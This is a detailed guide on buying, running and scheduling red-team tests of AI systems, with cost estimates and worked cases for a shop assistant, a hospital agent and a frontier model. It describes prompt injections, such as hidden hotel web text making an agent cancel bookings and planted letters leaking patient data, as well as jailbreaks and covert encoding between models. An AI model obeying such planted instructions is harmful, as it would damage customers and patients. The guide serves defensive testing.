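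In September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, by the end of December. There are no penalties for missing the deadline, and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

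An auditor might only read the company's own test results and never run adaptive attacks, so the value of a commitment to hire one depends on the terms of the contract.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress.

| Proposal | Who would check the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | independent verification organisations | block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
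| MONITOR Act | independent verification organisations | refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | government evaluators inside the companies | set safety standards and block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, also included independent audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its requirements varied with the developer's size. Some in the industry support such rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory third-party reviews.

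If developers could choose and pay private verifiers, the verifiers might go easy on them to win repeat business. Government evaluators would avoid this problem, but the state would have to recruit enough skilled people. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem.

### What does outside testing cost?

Commercial testing firms generally quote a price for each job, so the most useful public figures on cost come from bounties and research. Anthropic's payments averaged about $20 per hour of participants' time in the first bounty scheme for its classifiers, and about $15 per hour in its 2025 public challenge.

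These rates are so low because most participants earned nothing. The rates also leave out the cost of running the scheme and reading the reports. A well-known developer can attract hundreds of people this way, but a small company might attract nobody, and neither can be sure that anyone with the right expertise will take part.

Automated attacks cost even less. A single injection cost under $10 in Google DeepMind's tests, and Microsoft's AutoRISE produced 400 prompts for $116. Much of the remaining cost goes to people who can set up such a program, adapt it to the defence and check the results.

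The EU's financial rules give some idea of how much work a thorough human-run test takes. An external team needs a manager and at least two testers, and the attack phase must last at least 12 weeks. Three people working full-time would spend about 1,440 hours on that phase alone, which would cost $288,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. A budget of $40,000 would buy 200 hours, or two people for two and a half weeks.

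Permanent staff usually cost less per hour than consultants, but the company pays them all year. So hiring a full-time red teamer makes much more sense for a developer that changes its product every week than for one that needs a single test before launch.

### How to judge a bidder

The European Commission's rules for financial firms are a reasonable starting point. External testers must provide detailed CVs, certificates, at least five references and proof of insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The testing team's manager needs five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and the other testers need two years each. External testers can't work for a company that supplies the threat research while helping to defend the firm's systems.

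Experience of attacking computer networks is useful, especially when an AI agent can run code or use other software. But a tester can have years of that experience without ever having written a jailbreak, so a buyer should also ask how the bidder would attack the specific system being tested.

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How would you attack our system? | asks about the design and looks for assumptions to violate | runs the same tool for every client |
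| What do you do when an attack fails? | shows a past report in which the testers changed their approach | offers a single success rate from a fixed list |
| How do you grade the results? | has people read a sample and gives the grader's error rates | relies on an AI grader that nobody has checked |
| Who will do the work? | names the testers | leaves it to unnamed subcontractors |
| What else do you sell? | nothing that depends on the findings | a filter that happens to fix whatever they find |

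A short paid trial is better evidence of a bidder's skill than a sales presentation. The buyer can give two bidders a day each with an old version of the system that has several known flaws, without telling them what the flaws are. A bidder that misses the obvious flaws probably shouldn't get the contract, and one that finds a flaw nobody knew about is probably worth a higher fee.

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that the contract cover confidential information, security measures and audits, and ban subcontracting. It also suggests agreeing in advance on who is liable if the testing causes damage. The financial rules require testers to remove any malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

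The buyer should also ask for the full record of the attacks, including the failed ones. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI usually has each red teamer document findings in a set format, which commonly includes the prompt and reply, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. With that record, the buyer's own staff can repeat the successful attacks after every repair. If the report contains only a summary, the buyer may have to pay the testers to come back.

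### A shop's customer-service assistant

Suppose an online shop rents a model from a large developer and uses it to answer customers' questions. The assistant can look up orders and give refunds of up to $50. The shop has three web developers and no AI specialist.

Paying an outside firm to spend weeks trying to jailbreak the model would be poor value. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that a company using a commercial model can generally do only black-box testing of the model itself, and that the provider has often already dealt with known attacks. The provider's terms may also limit the number of queries. If the testers found a new jailbreak, the shop could report it but couldn't retrain the model.

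The shop fully controls its own software, which is also where an attack could cost it money. A customer might find a phrase that always produces a refund and post it online. If 400 people used it before anyone noticed, the shop would lose $20,000. A daily limit on total refunds, enforced by ordinary code, would prevent most of that loss whatever the model does. Similar code should let the assistant retrieve only the logged-in customer's orders.

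The shop should test internally. A developer who didn't build the assistant can spend a few days trying to get around the assistant's limits, then try to cause the more embarrassing failures, such as insulting a customer. This costs almost nothing and gives the shop some of the independence recommended in the Japanese guidance.

A short external test would be worth the money if the assistant could change delivery addresses or see customers' payment details, because a mistake could then affect thousands of people. Even without those powers, the shop should buy one if none of its developers knows how to check the software's limits.

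### A hospital's document agent

A hospital buys an agent that reads referral letters and patient records, writes summaries for doctors and drafts replies. The letters come from outside the hospital, so an attacker could plant instructions in one. The agent might then copy another patient's details into a reply. It might also leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary, with or without an attacker.

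The possible harm is severe. A typical hospital has nobody who specialises in attacking language models, but it does have people who know which mistakes are dangerous. A nurse, for example, may see at once that a fluent summary has left out a crucial fact. The hospital should therefore use both external and internal testers. A commissioned firm should lead the attacks, and the hospital's own staff should help plan the scenarios and grade the results. The Japan AI Safety Institute's list of experts for healthcare includes doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law.

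The hospital should choose the testing firm itself rather than rely only on a test the supplier paid for, because the supplier wants to make a sale and the hospital will have to deal with any failure. The hospital should still ask for the supplier's results, which could help its own testers avoid repeating work.

External testers can work without seeing real patients' records if they attack a copy of the system filled with invented patients. The institute warns that results from a copy may differ from those in live use, so the hospital's IT staff should check that the live system has the same permissions and filters. The hospital can also reduce the danger by having staff approve every letter before it goes out, though a busy person may approve a bad one.

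Cost could be a problem for a small hospital. DORA allows several financial firms to share a test of a common IT supplier, led by one of the firms, when separate tests could disrupt the supplier's other customers or expose their data. Hospitals that use the same agent could share a test in a similar way to save money. Five hospitals sharing a $40,000 test would pay $8,000 each, although each would still have to test how the agent connects to that hospital's records.

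### A frontier model that blocks weapons help

Suppose a large developer is about to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed. Almost every factor in favour of external testing applies. The harm could be catastrophic, the public would bear most of it, and people outside the company have good reason to doubt its own assessment of the safeguards.

The developer still needs a strong internal team to attack prototypes and check fixes. External testers should join once the safeguards are complete enough that the testers' findings won't immediately become obsolete, but early enough to leave time for a redesign. If they start a week before launch, the developer will be under pressure to patch each jailbreak individually to stay on schedule.

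This case calls for several kinds of outsider:

- Government specialists can work with secret information about weapons and judge whether an answer would really help.
- Independent evaluators can attack the safeguards and check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions. Unless an exception applies, a developer that has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code needs them anyway.
- Bounty hunters can try a wide range of jailbreaks that a small team might not think of.

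Most of these people don't need to know how to make a weapon. A jailbreak specialist can collect the model's answers and pass them to a small group with security clearance, who grade them and report only a score. This keeps the most dangerous information within that group. Waiting for feedback slows the attackers down, so they should get more time.

The developer should decide before testing begins what would delay the release. A sensible rule is that if any team finds a universal jailbreak, the launch waits until the developer has repaired the safeguards and the people who found the jailbreak have attacked them again. Without such a rule, managers may be tempted to discount a jailbreak found by outsiders because the internal team found none, even though the internal team's failure is weak evidence about the danger once someone else has succeeded.

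If no qualified outside tester is available, the EU's Code would let the developer go ahead after considering the uncertainty. For this model, the developer should wait. Outsiders may be unlikely to find a universal jailbreak, but the possible loss is so large that a delay of a few weeks is almost certainly worth it.

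## How does adaptive testing fit into a regular assessment cycle?

A red team's result describes one version of a system, attacked by particular people using the methods they knew at the time. Ahmad and colleagues point out that systems often change after release, so an old finding may no longer apply, and a risk that once looked small may have grown.

A company that rents a model may get a new version from the provider without changing any of its own code. The new model will probably resist some of the old attacks, since jailbreaks transfer poorly between models, but it may be vulnerable to others that nobody tried on the old one. The company's own changes can also weaken the system. A developer might shorten the protective prompt to save money and delete the line about distrusting instructions in emails. New tools increase the possible harm, because an injection can do much more damage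 through an agent that can send messages than through one that can only read them.

A good test result can become outdated even when the system stays the same, because attackers improve. Google DeepMind's tests with agent swarms showed that a model that holds up well against one attacker may fail often against a stronger one.

The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore recommends testing periodically after release and when the protective prompt, the security measures or the model's parameters change. Systems that learn from their users' messages need particular care, since users can change them without a new release.

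### One full round of testing

The institute divides a round of red teaming into 15 steps. Suppose a travel company is about to launch an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up hotels on the web and changes bookings.

**Planning (steps 1–5).** The agent's managers propose the test and senior management approves it (step 1). The managers then find the money and people, and hire a third party if they need one (step 2). In step 3, the team studies diagrams of the system, lists its defences, and chooses the scope, level of access and schedule. The diagrams show where the model's text goes. Here, some of it becomes commands to the booking system.

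Step 4 is to prepare the test environment, with accounts, access keys and logs. The team may also ask to have some security alarms switched off so that the attacks don't flood the staff with alerts. I would be cautious about this, because the team then can't learn whether anyone would notice a real attack.

Step 5 settles whom to call if something breaks, when to stop, and what to do if a real attack happens during the test.

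Steps 6–10 are the attack phase. In step 6, attack specialists, data scientists and business staff work out what could go wrong and how much damage it would do. For example, a hotel might hide text on its web page that makes the agent cancel bookings at a rival hotel. Step 7 is to turn this into a plan that names the entry point and the techniques to try.

Step 8 has three stages. The team first tries a wide range of known attacks on individual prompts, then adapts the successful ones to the system being tested, and finally runs them against the whole system, revising them based on its responses. A company that stopped after the first stage would have done little more than a static test. The institute warns that automated tools report many false successes, so an expert should check them by hand.

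The team records its attacks as it goes (step 9). It then asks the company to close the temporary accounts and restore any defences relaxed for the test (step 10). This is easy to forget, and a defence left relaxed would be a vulnerability created by the test.

**Reporting and repair (steps 11–15).** The team analyses the results (step 11) and reports each successful attack, why it counts as a success and whether the system's operators detected it (step 12). The team should raise urgent flaws before the report is ready. The agent's managers add the likely effect on the business (step 13) and draw up a repair plan (step 14), which may combine emergency and lasting measures. For example, the travel company could switch off automatic cancellations at once, then build a confirmation page that works outside the model. Step 15 is to check that the repairs worked.

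The last two steps are the weakest part of the guide. The red team disbands once management approves the repair plan, and the company can then check a repair by inspecting settings or reading documents, attacking the system again only "if necessary". Inspecting settings can confirm that a new filter is on, but not whether an attacker can get past it. The people who found the flaw should stay available until they have attacked the repaired system, and a contract with an outside firm should include a few days for this.

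Later rounds can be smaller. The institute suggests testing one part of the system at a time and then the whole, or focusing on a threat that has become more worrying.

### Turning findings into regression tests

The records from step 9 let the company replay old attacks after every change. One replay of each isn't enough, because a model's responses vary. If an attack used to succeed with probability $p$ per attempt, the number of replays needed is

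$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To keep an unrepaired system's chance of passing at 5% or less, testers need to replay an attack nine times if it used to work 30% of the time, and 59 times if it worked 5% of the time. A partly repaired system can still pass. If the repair cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 5%, the system would pass all nine replays about 63% of the time.

The tests should also include harmless requests that resemble the attacks. Otherwise, the travel company could address the cancellation flaw by refusing every cancellation and still get a perfect test result.

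For DALL-E 3, OpenAI built a larger test set by having GPT-4 expand testers' prompts into many similar ones, which the company could then run automatically. Ahmad and colleagues see this as a way to get more value from expensive human testing. Before a finding can become a test with a correct answer, someone has to decide whether it violates the company's policies and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one.

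A finding can also lead to a broader test. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then studied whether the model could encrypt or compress a message so that another model could recover it. A test of a general ability like this will probably stay useful longer than the original prompts.

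A system can pass regression tests and still not be robust, because the fix may block only the known attacks. Google DeepMind found with Gemini 2.5 that a model can block most replayed attacks but remain vulnerable to newly tuned ones. Having GPT-4 write variations of the known attacks doesn't solve this problem, since the variations mostly reword ideas the testers already had.

A red team can catch the most superficial repairs by hiding some attacks from the engineers. Suppose it finds 40 working injections that use eight techniques. It gives the engineers the injections from six techniques and keeps the rest back. If the repaired system blocks all the attacks the engineers saw and none of the hidden ones, they have repaired the examples but not the underlying weakness. The team splits the attacks by technique because a random split would put near-copies of the same attack in both groups.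 It should reveal the hidden attacks as soon as the check is over, and it shouldn't hide any that work on a product already in use.

Even the hidden attacks use techniques the team already knows, so each round also needs new adaptive attacks from someone who has studied the repaired defence and looked for the assumptions it now relies on.

A report is clearer if it gives the number of old flaws that have returned separately from the success rate of new attacks. A combined success rate can fall even when the system hasn't changed. For example, if 10 of 100 stored attacks still work and the company adds 100 that target flaws it has already fixed, the rate falls from 10% to 5%.

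### The EU Code's triggers and deadlines

Under the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, developers run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life and a full assessment less often. The lighter evaluations can be automated.

The lighter evaluations happen at trigger points that each developer chooses and justifies in advance. A trigger point can depend on time, the computing power used in training, the stage of development, who has access to the model or what it can do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests some specific ones:

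- each doubling of effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model
- the end of each phase of training after the initial one
- before new teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools
- before the model runs important operations inside the company

METR offers these trigger points as an example and doesn't endorse the framework as a whole. They would suit red teams well, since old results may stop applying at each one. But the Code exempts the lighter evaluations from its detailed quality rules, including the requirement to test safeguards under attack, so a developer could run a static test at every trigger point and still comply.

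A full assessment has four stages. The developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before putting a model on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition has arisen that the developer said in advance would undermine its case.
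- The model's abilities, behaviour or tools have changed materially, or will soon.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different products.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the earlier tests were misleading, or testing methods have improved materially.

A new jailbreak technique that bypasses a safeguard the developer relied on would probably fall under the last of these. The deadlines depend on what has happened.

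| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case | full assessment before the change reaches the market |
| The developer learns of another reason to doubt its safety case | updated report within a "reasonable" time |
| Nothing in particular has happened, but the model is among the developer's most capable on the market | updated report at least every six months |
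| The developer's overall safety framework needs review | every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think it is inadequate or that staff aren't following it |

Six months is far shorter than the three years that EU law allows between threat-led tests at financial firms. But the developer can skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed since the last report. The last exception is hard to justify for safeguards, because attackers may have improved since then. The developer would still have to act on evidence of a new weakness, but someone has to look for that evidence.

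What the developer does between assessments is therefore important. The Code requires monitoring after release and suggests bounties, user feedback, and watching public forums and social media for signs of misuse, among other methods. Developers must also give enough independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models, with the same exception for "similarly safe or safer" ones.

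The Code doesn't cover the travel company in the example, which would have to set its own trigger points for its agent.

### How often do the leading developers test again?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code, so the same minimum applies to each of them.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

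The policy's main text sets no fixed interval for attacking the safeguards. For the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to assess the threat of jailbreaks continually through red teaming, bounties and intelligence about attackers. That could be better than a test every six months if the effort stays high, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether Anthropic has followed the plan. A new risk report doesn't guarantee a new round of attacks either, since Anthropic could rely partly on earlier results.

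Outsiders have a smaller guaranteed role. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the safeguards work. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, can also ask for an outside review. Reviewers examine Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, which is useful but doesn't necessarily involve running attacks.

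OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely heavily on automation for repeat tests. The table summarises how the three companies have tested their models, including the programmes described in earlier sections.

| Developer | Repeat testing by its own staff | Testing and checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | continual red teaming of its weapons safeguards, now partly automated | bounties, government institutes, METR staff inside the company |
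| OpenAI | automated attackers for its browser agent and for training new models | bounties, government institutes, four embedded assessors with agreed projects |
| Google DeepMind | automated attacks on new versions of Gemini | public contests, METR's pilot in early 2026 |

The Code sets the firmest date for outside testing, because a full assessment normally includes independent evaluators. But a developer doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and the developer initially decides which parts those are.

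### Can testing keep up with releases?

If a company releases a new version every two weeks, a test lasting the Code's usual minimum of 20 business days will finish when the tested version is two releases behind. A shorter test gives a more current result but leaves less time to design attacks.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that in 2024 it completed a set of tests for dangerous abilities three days after a three-month deadline. Some of the tests also lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. The company extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

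Longer intervals also leave flaws undetected for longer. If flaws appear at random times and only scheduled tests find them, the average flaw exists for half the interval before the next test starts, which is six months with annual tests and three months with six-monthly ones. Longer intervals make sense only if trigger points catch the important changes between scheduled tests.

The best compromise is to choose tests based on what has changed. A small edit to the prompt may need only regression tests, which can run in an hour. A new tool needs adaptive attacks aimed at that tool, and a new model needs a much broader test. Small changes can add up, so the company should still schedule a full round even if no single change seems to require one.

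A developer can also slow its releases. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. A pause gives testers time to study new models properly, but models already in use still need testing because they can still be attacked.

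Continuous automated attacks are the most promising way to keep up with frequent changes. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran from April 20 to September 11.

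This is strong evidence that automation can take over much of the routine search for jailbreaks. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and the comparison covered only its biological weapons classifiers, although the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. Anthropic also used the bounty hunters as the standard of comparison, so if it stopped paying them, it would lose its best way of noticing that people have found something its system misses.

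An automated attacker can test every new version overnight, but it would probably miss an unexpected kind of failure, such as GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices. Results from a company's own attacker also aren't an independent assessment.

Bounties bring in new people and ideas all year, but participants choose when to take part and what to attack. A month with few reports may mean that the system is secure or that few people were testing it. A company also can't rely on a bounty to test a particular change by a deadline.

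Standing access lets outside testers start work without weeks of negotiation over contracts and accounts. It also lets them follow a system as it develops, so they don't have to learn it from scratch each time, though they still need time to attack it. The longer they work with one developer, the more they may come to share its assumptions. Replacing some of the testers every year or two would help counter this.

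### A one-year calendar

The travel company plans to launch its agent in March. It rents the model and employs a few software engineers and one security specialist. The events after the launch are invented, but a company could face any of them.

| When and why | Test | Tester | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: launch approaching | full 15-step round | outside firm (20 person-days), helped by staff | working attacks, success rates by number of attempts, false refusals | which powers the agent gets at launch |
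| February: repairs finished | replays, then new attacks on the repaired parts | same firm (4 person-days) | flaws that remain | launch, delay, or launch without some powers |
| All year: any change to the prompt, filters or code | regression tests | automatic, with an engineer reading the failures | old flaws that have returned, harmless requests newly refused | whether to release the change |
| Every week from March | automated adaptive attacks on a copy of the agent | security specialist | new working attacks | what to repair first |
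| May: provider offers a new model | regression tests and three days of adaptive attacks | staff who didn't build the agent | comparison of the old and new models | whether to switch |
| July: agent about to gain the power to charge cards | adaptive attacks on the payment tool | outside firm (5 person-days) | whether planted text can trigger a payment | whether to allow payments, and up to what amount |
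| September: monitoring detects an injection on a hotel's website | reproduction of the attack, then variations | security specialist, starting the same day | how the attack works and which customers it affected | whether to switch off web browsing until the repair is ready |
| November: annual review | full round | a different outside firm (15 person-days) | new flaws, and what earlier tests missed | next year's budget, and which powers the agent keeps |

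The outside firms work 44 person-days in total, which costs about $70,000 at $200 an hour. If the company can't afford this, it should limit the January test to the agent's most dangerous powers and keep the February retest, because otherwise it would launch with little idea whether the repairs worked.

Management should agree in January on what would stop a release. For example, any attack that moves money or reveals another customer's data could block the launch, while the fix for one that makes the agent swear could wait.

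In May, the staff should attack both models from scratch with the same budget. Replaying only the attacks that worked on the old model would make the new one look safer than it is, because nobody has yet looked for the new model's particular weaknesses. The company needs time for this testing, so its contract should require the provider to give notice of a new version and keep the old one available for several weeks.

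The September incident requires a different order of work. The company should first limit the damage, switching off web browsing if necessary, and then study variations of the attack. Once the fix is ready, the company adds the original attack to its regression tests, and the specialist looks for new ways around the fix.

In November, the second firm should work for its first week without seeing the earlier findings. If its findings overlap little with the earlier ones, many flaws probably remain, and the company should plan another outside test before the following November. The review should also examine which changes trigger a test. If the hotel attack became possible because of a change that hadn't triggered one, the company should add that kind of change to its list.
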